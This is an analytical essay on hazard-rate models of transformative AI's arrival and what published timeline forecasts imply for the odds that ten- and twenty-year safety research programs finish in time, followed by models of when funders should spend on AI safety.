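### Hazards that peak

The proof requires only that the average hazard rate not fall, so it also covers some hazards that peak. Suppose transformative AI requires two breakthroughs, which come independently at fixed rates of 10% and 20% a year. The hazard starts at zero because both are missing. It peaks at 11.1% after about 14 years and then falls towards 10%, since by then the slower breakthrough is usually the only one left. The average rises throughout, so the curve still crosses the fixed-rate curve at its median and stays below it.

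*Tolerance and Confidence Limits for Classes of Distributions Based on Failure Rate* (Barlow and Proschan, 1966) gives an engineering version of this example, a machine that runs until two separate branches have both failed. A teaching note from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, works through one such machine and is the source for the date of the peak.

The result may not hold if the hazard drops by more. A forecaster's overall hazard can fall even if they expect the hazard to rise forever in every scenario. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging two curves with rising hazards can produce a curve whose hazard does not always rise.

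Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, a fast one where the median arrival time for transformative AI is five years and a slow one where it is forty, and that arrival times in both follow Weibull curves of shape 2. The overall median is 10.5 years. The overall hazard peaks at nearly 10% a year around year five and is below 2% by year fifteen, because if AI hasn't arrived by then, the world is almost certainly the slow one. The twenty-year program has a 42% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, compared with 27% under a fixed rate with the same median.

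The crossing result therefore applies to the forecaster's final curve, averaged over all the scenarios. Someone who argues that growing compute makes the hazard rise in each scenario has not shown that twenty-year research faces worse odds than under a fixed rate, unless they are also fairly sure which scenario they are in.

Funders often have only two or three points on a forecaster's curve. The simplest way to fill in the rest is to assume a fixed hazard rate between each pair of points. Chan and colleagues prove that if the true hazard never falls, this method never understates the chance of arrival between the points. It therefore tends to slightly understate the chance that research will finish before transformative AI arrives. On the Weibull curve, for example, joining the points at ten and twenty years gives S(15) as 18%, when the true figure is 21%.

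Beyond the last date the forecaster supplies, the error goes the other way and can be much larger. Suppose the forecaster supplies only S(5) = 84% and S(10) = 50%. The average hazard between those dates is 10.4% a year, and extending it for another decade gives S(20) as 18%, when the true figure is 6%. This error is the more worrying one because twenty-year programs will often run past the last date that a forecaster has thought about carefully.

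### Break-even multiples and yearly discounts

A funder may have to choose between a modest result that matures in five years and a more important one that matures in twenty. If the early result is worth 1 and the late one is worth V, their expected values are S(5) and V × S(20). They are equal when

V = S(5)/S(20),

which is the break-even multiple. With a ten-year median it is 71%/25%, or 2.8, under the fixed rate. Under the rising rate it is 84%/6.25%, or 13.5. The Gompertz curve with the same median gives 10.1.

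Research that lays the foundations of a field might well be three times as valuable as a quick improvement to current methods, but it is much harder to defend the claim that it is thirteen times as valuable, especially when nobody can measure the value of either in advance.

With a fixed rate, the multiple depends only on the gap between the two dates, so a delay of fifteen years always requires the later result to be worth 2.8 times as much. With a rising rate, the multiple also depends on when the gap falls. If both dates are well before the median, the multiple can be smaller than under the fixed rate. For example, a result due in five years must be worth 1.32 times as much as one due next year under the fixed rate, but only 1.18 times as much under the rising one. If one date is before the median and the other after it, then by the crossing result the multiple is at least as large as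 under the fixed rate.

The last section gave reasons to think the hazard might rise for some years and then fall. In a simple version of this, the hazard rises in proportion to time until year ten, as before, and then halves every five years. The median is still ten years. The table shows how much expected value a program loses if it takes one year longer than planned.

| Year in which the program is due | Loss from one more year, fixed rate | Loss, rising rate | Loss, rate that peaks in year 10 |
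|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

For a twenty-year program, the average yearly discount is 6.9% under the fixed rate, 13.9% under the rising rate and 7.2% under the rate that peaks. Under the peaking rate, the yearly risk is lower than the fixed rate in the program's early and last years and higher in the middle years. These differences nearly cancel, so survival over twenty years is 24%, compared with 25% under the fixed rate. The break-even multiple under the peaking rate is 3.6.

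After about 21.5 years, the survival curve with the peak crosses back above the fixed-rate curve. By year thirty, survival is 20% with the peak and 12.5% with the fixed rate. The crossing result doesn't rule out this second crossing, because the average hazard has fallen.

Survival over twenty years depends heavily on when the hazard peaks. If the hazard keeps rising until year fifteen before it starts to halve every five years, survival drops from 24% to 10%, and the break-even multiple rises to 8.5. For a twenty-year program, knowing when rapid progress might run out is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how fast the hazard is rising now.

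### The cost of starting late

In all three models, a ten-year research program that begins now has a 50% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If a funder instead waits ten years and starts the program only if transformative AI hasn't arrived, the chance of finishing in time is S(20)/S(10). That is 50% under the fixed rate, 12.5% under the rising rate, and 47% under the rate that peaks in year ten.

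Engineers call a part "new better than used" if a new one is at least as likely as an old one to last any given number of years. In symbols, as *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014) defines it,

S(s + T) ≤ S(s) × S(T).

A hazard that never falls satisfies this inequality, because the total hazard over the T years that begin in year s is at least as large as over the T years that begin today. Dividing both sides by S(s) shows that a program of length T is no more likely to finish in time if it begins after s years without transformative AI than if it begins now. If the hazard only falls, as with the unknown fixed rates discussed earlier, the inequality reverses.

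The 12.5% already accounts for what a forecaster would learn from ten years without transformative AI. Other news during that decade, such as a slump in chip production, could raise or lower the figure. But if today's forecast is consistent, the revised figures must average 12.5% over everything that might happen in such a decade.

A late start can look better than it is, as in the earlier example with two possible rates. With a peak in year ten, a ten-year program that starts after twenty years without transformative AI has an 83% chance of finishing in time, but there is only a 24% chance of getting that far. Seen from today, the postponed program has a 20% chance of finishing in time, compared with 50% if it starts now.

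Postponing a ten-year program by ten years lowers its chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives by as much as doubling its length, because either way it finishes after twenty years. Postponing it by five years reduces its expected value by 29% under the fixed rate, 39% with the peak and 58% under the rising rate.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some of the work that would be valuable on long timelines can't be postponed without loss. If the yearly chance of transformative AI is rising, this is a serious problem for a policy of waiting, because by the time a funder has good evidence that timelines were long, the yearly chance is high and most of the opportunity for slow research is gone.

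### Programs of uncertain length

Research rarely keeps to a schedule. Suppose that a program's length L is uncertain and has nothing to do with when transformative AI arrives. Its chance of finishing in time is then an average of the survival probabilities for all the possible lengths, in which each counts according to its probability p(L):

chance of finishing in time = Σ p(L) × S(L).

Take the fixed rate with a ten-year median. A program that lasts exactly ten years has a 50% chance. Now suppose that the program is equally likely to succeed at any moment, given that it hasn't succeeded yet, and takes ten years on average. Its length then has an exponential distribution, and the program is in a race between two events with constant rates. Success comes at 10% a year and transformative AI at 6.9%, so the chance that success comes first is

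0.1/(0.1 + 0.0693) = 59%.

Under the rising rate, the figure is 60%. The spread in finishing times helps because a lucky program may finish in two or three years, when transformative AI probably hasn't arrived, while an unlucky one loses less because its chance was already poor.

But most of this gain comes from holding the average length at ten years. An exponential length with that average has a median of just under seven years, so the program will probably finish well before year ten. If the median is ten years instead, the average is 14.4 years and the advantage disappears. The program's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives is then exactly 50% under the fixed rate and 49% under the rising rate.

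Even when the average length stays the same, spread can hurt.

| Length of the program | Chance, fixed rate | Chance, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 years | 71% | 84% |
| 2 or 8 years, equally likely | 72% | 81% |
| Exactly 20 years | 25% | 6% |
| 10 or 30 years, equally likely | 31% | 25% |

The difference depends on how the survival curve bends. With a fixed yearly chance of transformative AI, the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. Finishing three years early therefore always raises the chance of finishing before transformative AI by more than finishing three years late lowers it, so spread in the finishing time always helps if the average stays the same.

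With the rising rate, the curve is nearly flat at first and gets steeper until about eight and a half years from now, when transformative AI is most likely to arrive as seen from today. Within that period, a delay hurts a program more than finishing early by the same amount helps it, so the five-year program does worse if it might take two years or eight than if it is certain to take five. After that, the curve flattens again, and uncertainty about how long a program will take improves its chances.

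If the hazard is rising, uncertainty about its length greatly improves a twenty-year program's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. That chance rises from 6% to 25% if the program might take ten years or thirty, and almost all of the 25% comes from the possibility of finishing in ten. A funder who expects a rising hazard should therefore ask how likely a long program is to finish early, because its average length is a poor guide to its chances.

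These gains depend on programs being as likely to finish early as late, but research plans tend to be optimistic. If a program planned for ten years is equally likely to take ten or twenty, its chance of finishing in time falls from 50% to 38% under the fixed rate and to 28% under the rising one.

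## What published forecasts imply for ten- and twenty-year programs

The hazard curves compared so far are illustrations, but most published forecasts contain enough numbers to recover a real one. Forecasters usually give the probability that a milestone arrives in each of several periods, or the dates by which its probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Dividing the probability for a period by the probability still remaining when the period begins gives the chance of arrival in that period, given no earlier arrival. The average hazard rate over the period is

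h = ln(S at the start / S at the end) / length in years.

### Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term

Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. Ord divided the forecast by US presidential term.

| Period | Probability | Remaining at the start | Chance, given no earlier arrival | Average hazard rate |
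|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 12% a year |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | 17% a year |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | 11% a year |
| Later | 24% | 24% | | |

The third period has the lowest raw probability, but only 37% of the probability remains by 2033, and 35% of that falls within the next four years. The current term's 28% is a slightly higher yearly rate than this 35%, because the term had less than three years left.

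The hazard rate also peaks more sharply than four-year averages show. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. If that means mid-2030, the hazard rate averages about 25% a year from January 2029 to mid-2030, and about 12% a year for the rest of the four-year term.

The third period ends in January 2037, three weeks after the ten-year program matures. Its chance of finishing in time is therefore 24%, with no interpolation needed. (That is as seen from March 2026. The quiet months since then raise it to about 26%, and they matter less for forecasts with lower hazards.)

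The twenty-year program finishes at the end of 2046, so we need the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. Ord says that Kokotajlo left a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away, after about 2051. If the hazard is constant between 2037 and 2051, it is 6% a year, and the chance for the program is 13%. A more natural assumption is that the hazard falls gradually. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which has this effect, the chance is 12%.

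A fixed hazard rate with the same median would give the ten- and twenty-year programs an 18% and a 3.5% chance of finishing before transformative AI. Kokotajlo is a leading figure among people who expect AI soon, yet his forecast gives the twenty-year program more than three times that 3.5% chance. The crossing result from the last section doesn't apply to his forecast, because its average hazard falls over time.

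### Ord's own forecast

Ord's forecast is for transformative AI itself. He gives a 10% chance within 3 years, about 20% within 5, 50% by 2038 and 90% within 100 years. If 2038 is twelve years away and the hazard rate is constant within each interval, that rate is 3.5% a year for the first three years, 5.9% for the next two, 6.7% from then until 2038, and 1.8% from 2038 to the 100-year mark.

The ten-year program matures shortly before Ord's median, so its chance is easy to pin down. Interpolation gives 54%.

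The twenty-year figure is much less certain, because Ord gave no point between 2038 and the 2120s. Three curves that pass through every point he published give different chances that the program finishes before transformative AI arrives. The constant hazard of 1.8% gives 43%, but it requires the hazard to drop suddenly by almost three quarters in 2038. The fading curve gives 37%. If the hazard stayed at 6.7% until the end of 2046 and only then fell sharply, the chance would be 28%.

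### The AI Futures Project in August and November

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave dates for their Automated Coder milestone. They used the same model but chose their own inputs and adjusted the results by judgment. The table gives each author's average hazard rate between the 10% and 50% dates and between the 50% and 90% dates. The survival ranges come from the fading curve and the constant hazard.

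| Forecaster | Median | Hazard rate before the median | Hazard rate after it | S at the end of 2036 | S at the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | 71% | 67% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Halstead | January 2029 | 29% | 8% | 20–27% | 11–13% |
| Lifland | January 2030 | 23% | 4% | 29–38% | 19–26% |

Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts hardly differ before the median. Their medians are a year apart, but Lifland gives about twice the chance Halstead does that there will still be no Automated Coder at the end of 2046. That difference comes almost entirely from the years after 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast reaches a 90% chance of an Automated Coder in April 2030, while Lifland's reaches it in October 2070.

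An Automated Coder is not transformative AI, so these figures are not the chances that transformative AI will arrive before each program ends. They do show that a median is a poor guide to the twenty-year figure, even among three people who work together.

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts sharply. As of November, they all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which implies an average hazard of about 29% a year. A chance of at least 50% by the end of 2027 implies an average hazard of at least 61% a year.

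METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change. The team also tried several simple extrapolations. One extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste and gave July or September 2027, depending on how the team treated uncertainty about the inputs. Another extended the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated and gave late 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The median was February 2027 among the runs of the team's full model that matched METR's estimate.

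These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors also published quickly, warned of possible modeling errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had been wrong.

They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, which implies an average hazard rate of 38% to 92% a year until the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's presidential-term forecast is for the same milestone, so the two can be compared. His March forecast implied a rate of about 12% a year.

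The published figures stop there, so they don't determine either program's chance of finishing before such an AI arrives. For example, if 2027 ends without one and the hazards in Kokotajlo's March forecast apply from then on, the ten-year program would have a 10% to 19% chance of finishing first, and the twenty-year program 6% to 10%. These chances may be too low, since the absence of such an AI through 2027 would itself be evidence that the forecast was wrong about the acceleration.

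### The condition that nobody slows down

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August ones assumed that developers go as fast as technically feasible. A funder needs a forecast that accounts for the possibility of a slowdown.

The chance of a slowdown depends partly on whether people think one is possible. Amodei wrote at the end of November that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues instead for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the US probably could not do it alone.

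A slowdown on that scale would make the ten-year program much more likely to finish in time. Suppose the program has a 15% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of an international agreement that delays transformative AI until after 2036. The program's overall chance is then 0.8 × 15% + 20%, or 32%, and 20 of those 32 percentage points come from the agreement. On very short timelines, the prospects for slow research may depend more on politics than on the exact shape of the technical forecast.

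### A panel that expects AGI around mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much slower forecast. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) about AGI. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

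If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert forecast is 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast is 2047. The median in each group gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. On the same condition, the experts' answers imply a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To remove the condition, multiply each probability by 0.8. The chance of arrival is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The overall median is about 2057, not 2050. (This combines medians from separate questions, so it need not match any individual's view.)

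Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100 also distorts the shape of the forecast, because the hazard rate must then rise without limit as 2100 approaches. Without that assumption, the experts' hazard rate is close to constant, at 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century.

On these figures, the ten-year program has an 83% chance of finishing before AGI and the twenty-year program has a 66% chance. Keeping the condition would lower the twenty-year program's chance to 57%.

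AGI in this survey is in some respects a stricter milestone than transformative AI, because experts were asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. On another question, they gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact would be at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040. If that counts as transformative AI, the average hazard is about 3% a year and the ten-year program's chance drops to about 73%.

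### A crowd that has changed its mind twice

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. These dates imply a hazard rate of 17% to 20% a year until March 2028, about 15% from then until November 2030, and 12% from then until October 2036.

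The ten-year program has close to a 25% chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives, since the last forecast date is just before the program matures. The twenty-year program's chance has to be extrapolated. It is 8% if the yearly chance of transformative AI stays at 12%, and 11% if that yearly chance falls.

In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Around June 2026, it was February 2033, almost three years later, and the same calculation gave the ten-year program a 36% chance. The median then moved most of the way back toward April 2030.

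*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* found that individual forecasters mostly moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone in its sample who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A ten-year program will outlast several such swings, so a funder who reconsiders whether to continue after each one will rarely complete a program.

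### The forecasts side by side

Figures marked "~" depend on interpolation, and the last row's figures for the second decade depend on extrapolation. The superforecasters' figures assume a constant yearly chance up to 2047, because the institute's summary gives only one date for them.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date of forecast | S at the end of 2036 | S at the end of 2046 | Average hazard to 2036 | Average hazard, 2037–2046 |
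|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | reported March 2026 | 24% | ~12–13% | 13% | ~6–7% |
| Ord | Transformative AI | March 2026 | ~54% | ~37–43% | ~6% | ~2–4% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, no slowdown | November 2026 | not recoverable | not recoverable | 38–92% to the end of 2027 | not recoverable |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | April–May 2026 | ~83% | ~66% | ~1.7% | ~2.3% |
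| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | April–May 2026 | ~77% | ~61% | ~2.4% | ~2.4% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | second half of 2026 | 25% | ~8–11% | 14% | ~8–12% |

Differences in milestones account for some of the spread, but probably not most of it. Kokotajlo's milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet he expected it decades earlier.

### Level and shape

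Two forecasters disagree only about the level of the hazard if one curve is the other stretched in time. Stretching a forecast by a factor c gives

S_new(T) = S(T/c), and h_new(T) = h(T/c)/c.

Stretching a forecast's timeline by a factor of c makes it reach each cumulative probability c times as late, with the hazard at that point divided by c. If no such stretch makes two forecasts match, they disagree about the shape of the hazard curve.

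Ord noticed that three experts' forecasts from 2023 had the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently". This is largely true of Kokotajlo's forecast and the expert panel's too. Kokotajlo's median in March was a little over four years away, while the panel's unconditional median was about 31 years away, roughly seven times as far. Stretching his forecast by that factor lowers its peak hazard from 17% a year to about 2.3%, and the peak then lasts from the late 2040s to the mid-2070s. The panel's hazard peaks at 2.7% a year between 2050 and 2065.

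The curves have similar shapes, but most of the twenty-year program falls after the peak on Kokotajlo's curve and before the peak on the panel's. Up to 2036, his average hazard is almost eight times the panel's. From 2037 to 2046, it is less than three times as high, and Ord's is close to the panel's. So these forecasters disagree far more about the next ten years than about the ten after that, if transformative AI has not arrived by then. Metaculus may be an exception, but its figures for the second decade are extrapolations.

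The forecasts for the Automated Coder differ in more than timescale. The hazard barely falls after the median on Kokotajlo's August curve but falls by more than four fifths on Lifland's, so stretching one curve along the time axis cannot produce the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore disagree about whether a missed date would be a sign of a long wait.

Wiblin's July review for 80,000 Hours helps to explain why someone might think so. Wiblin listed four uncertainties that separate people who think superintelligence might arrive in 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

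- how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided
- whether current methods lack something essential, such as original insight
- how far training on checkable tasks improves work that nobody can check automatically
- whether a shortage of computation would hold research back even after AI had automated it

These are mostly lasting facts about AI, so the apparent hazard will fall if the early 2030s pass quietly.

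The forecasts support a rising hazard for the next few years, but they give little support for one that keeps rising steeply into the 2040s. In the last section, a hazard growing in proportion to time gave a twenty-year program one eighth of a ten-year program's chance of finishing before transformative AI. Among the forecasts that reach 2046, that fraction is about half on Kokotajlo's March forecast and roughly 70% to 80% on Ord's and the panel's. For equal expected value, a result due at the end of 2046 would have to be worth about 3.4 times as much as one due at the end of 2031 on Kokotajlo's forecast, about twice as much on Ord's and 1.4 times as much on the panel's.

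### What past forecasts say about whom to trust

The ten-year program's chance is 24% on one of these forecasts and 83% on another, so a funder has to decide how much weight each deserves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

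Several of the misses were large. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

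These results are direct evidence against the panel's late dates, because many of the forecasts that Todd scored came from the same panel. The 2026 survey had a similar problem. Experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

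Even if the panel's experts overestimate every waiting time by a factor of two, there is still room for slow research. The ten-year program's chance would drop from 83% to 65%, and the twenty-year program's from 66% to 38%. These chances are roughly the same as those Ord's forecast already implies.

Todd's scoring is weaker evidence about transformative AI than about benchmarks. Most forecasters also predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Those outcomes are closer to what makes AI transformative than test scores are. The misses are also correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the new one. The faster progress did last, so everyone who had forecast slower progress was wrong on many questions at once.

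Other scorings favor neither side so clearly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the team had raised its estimate to 70% to 90%.

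The twenty-year program's chance depends on forecasts of the 2040s, which nobody has scored yet. Suppose a funder averages Kokotajlo's March curve with the expert panel's, ignoring the difference in milestones. With equal weights, the ten- and twenty-year programs' chances are 54% and 39%. If the funder gives Kokotajlo four times as much weight as the panel because of Todd's results, the chances fall to 36% and 23%. Even then, more than half of the twenty-year program's chance comes from the panel's curve. A good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust a forecaster's hazard for the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely AI progress is to be slow.

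## Models of when to spend on safety research under an uncertain arrival date

The forecasts above give a program's chance of finishing in time if it starts now. A funder can also invest the money and pay for more research later, at the risk that AGI arrives first. Two models, from 2021 and 2022, analyze this decision using a probability distribution over AGI's arrival date. Their dates and recommended spending rates are outdated, but their mechanisms are still usable.

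### One pool of capital

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models all donors to AI safety research as sharing one pool of capital. Once a decade they choose how much of it to spend, and the rest earns a return. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, so their logarithms follow bell curves. If the donors have bought enough research by the time AGI arrives, their payoff is the logarithm of their remaining capital. Otherwise, everyone dies and the payoff is zero.

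With a median arrival date of about 2050, which surveys of researchers suggested at the time, the best plan was to spend at most about 3% of the capital a year. With a ten-year median, it was to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI hadn't arrived. With a hundred-year median, it was to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. In general, spending was highest within a few decades of the median and fell once the median had passed.

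William Kiely objected in the comments that leftover money matters very little compared with getting safe AGI, so donors should just maximize the chance of safe AGI. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI. An earlier version of the model did maximize that chance, and shorter timelines called for faster spending there too. But it also spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, so the low percentages depend on how much donors value the money they have left.

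### The hazard of a log-normal distribution

The last section used log-normal curves to fill the gaps in Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts. To find the hazard rate, let m be the median wait and σ the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. Year t is then

z = ln(t/m)/σ

standard deviations from the center of the bell curve, and S(t) = 1 − Φ(z). One more year moves z forward by about 1/(σt), so the chance of arrival per year, seen from today, is φ(z)/(σt), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Dividing by S(t) gives

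h(t) = k(z)/(σt), with k(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

This has the same form as the threshold model's hazard. The factor k(z) is the hazard per standard deviation, which always rises, and 1/(σt) is the speed at which z advances, which always falls.

Early on, k(z) grows much faster than t, so the hazard rises from zero. Later, k(z) is close to z, so the hazard is roughly ln(t/m)/(σ²t). It then falls back towards zero because ln(t/m) grows more slowly than t. Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, showed that the hazard rises and then falls for every value of σ, and that the final decline is very slow.

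The hazard peaks where the two effects cancel, which is when k(z) − z = σ. At the median, z is 0 and k is 0.80, so the hazard peaks before the median if σ is above 0.80 and after it if σ is lower. In one of Dickens's illustrations, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300. That makes σ about 1.4, and the hazard peaks after six years, at 2.8% a year.

### Does the falling hazard explain the falling spending?

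The falling hazard explains only part of the drop in Dickens's best spending rate. With the ten-year median and a σ of 1.4, the chance of arrival is 50% in the first decade and 38% in the second, given no arrival in the first. The hazard therefore falls by about a quarter, while the best spending rate falls by 60% to 80%. If σ is 1, the chance is slightly higher in the second decade than in the first, so the hazard explains none of the drop in spending.

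Most of the drop probably comes from the research that donors have already bought. Donors start with none in the model, so their first purchases do the most good. In a simpler version, spending drops even though the hazard is constant. Suppose money grows at a rate r, the hazard h is lower than r, leftover money has no value, and each doubling of research is equally likely to be the one that makes AGI safe. The best plan is to spend a fraction h/r of the capital at once and then a fraction h of the remainder each year. Research and capital both grow at r − h from then on, so the trade-off between them stays the same. With a 5% return and a 2% hazard, donors spend 40% of their capital immediately and 2% of the remainder each year afterwards.

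The hazard matters more for when the money should run out. If leftover money has no value, a dollar kept until year t buys exp(rt) dollars of research, which is in time with probability S(t). Its expected contribution is proportional to

exp(rt) × S(t) = exp(rt − H(t)),

which grows while h(t) is below r and shrinks while it is above. Strictly, this test applies to the last dollar, because earlier dollars buy more safety and should go sooner.

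The results of Dickens's earlier version roughly matched this test. When returns were fairly low and timelines short, the model spent the whole remaining budget at some point, usually in or just before the decade of peak risk. When returns were high or timelines long, it always saved some money. With σ at 1.4 and a ten-year median, the hazard peaks at 8.4% a year, well above a 5% return. With a thirty-year median, it peaks at 2.8%, below that return.

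### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, separated research from influence, meaning the control that people worried about AI risk have over how companies develop AGI. Their single funder has a stock of money M and spends x_R a year on research and x_I on influence. With their central estimates, the stocks change as follows:

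dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I.

Because research spending has an exponent of 0.3, doubling the spending produces only 23% more new research. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI changes, and influence loses 25%. Influence also gets more expensive as competition increases, which c(t) represents.

Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, P. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of P,

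Q = 1/(1 + exp(−l × (P − P₀))),

where l sets how steep the curve is and P₀ is where the chance reaches one half. Extra preparedness adds little at the bottom of the curve, a lot in the middle and little again at the top. The funder maximizes

∫ Q(t) × h(t) × S(t) × exp(−0.02t) dt,

the chance of success if AGI arrives in year t, weighted by the chance that it arrives then. The 2% discount covers other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless.

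Cook and Corlouer solved this with optimal control, a method for choosing a whole path at once. It assigns each stock a changing value equal to what one more unit would add to the final chance of success. The funder spends until one more dollar would be worth the same in research, influence or the bank. They fitted a log-normal arrival curve to each of three medians and tried three levels of difficulty, with success chances of 25%, 10% and 4% if AGI arrived that year. The table gives average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital.

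| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

(For the last figure, they also give 6.5% and 9% in other places.) They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

If safety is hard, the funder has to spend quickly when AGI is close, but when AGI is further off does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve. The arrival curves also differ in how their hazards compare with the return on money. Cook and Corlouer expected that return to start at 20% a year and settle at 8.5%. These figures follow from the dates they fitted, counting from 2022.

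| Median | Most likely year | Hazard peaks in | Peak hazard | S after 10 years | S after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2027 | 2032 | 14.5% | 37% | 9% |
| 2040 | 2027 | 2030 | 4.5% | 70% | 46% |
| 2050 | 2033 | 2042 | 3.1% | 86% | 64% |

The 2030 median is the only case in which the hazard ever exceeds the long-run return, so the last-dollar test favors keeping some money back in the other two.

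The exact rates deserve little confidence. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs, "sometimes no more". When he later varied nearly all of them at random, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, near the bottom of the original range. The starting sum of $4 billion was also soon out of date, because more than half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after publication. In the model, a funder with much less money spends a smaller share of it at first.

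### Serial research and bets on late arrival

Cook and Corlouer made research more serial in their model, so that progress increasingly depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. They multiplied new research by R^(−0.5), where R is the stock of research, so a given amount of spending adds half as much once the stock has quadrupled. This raised the best spending rate. Making research easier to divide among many people also raised it, which surprised them less. They left further study of the serial result for later work.

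"Serial" here describes research that gets more expensive, not research that takes a long time, so that result doesn't directly support starting slow programs early. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) uses the related idea of serial depth, roughly the number of steps that have to follow one another, as one factor in when work is most useful. A program with ten such steps may need ten years however much money it has, a limit that Cook and Corlouer's equations don't include.

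They also asked when someone who expects AGI soon should bet on late arrival anyway, because near-term success looks out of reach. This strategy did better in the model only occasionally. One such case required a chance of success that was very low at first but rose steeply at a level of preparedness the funder could reach within a few decades. It also required a low discount rate, and influence that was either unimportant or not much more expensive later. Their example had a median arrival date of 2030, a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrived that year, and research that could largely substitute for influence.

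In the model, betting on late arrival means saving money now. Starting a twenty-year program is also a bet on late arrival, but it requires spending now, so the finding does not directly count against such a program.

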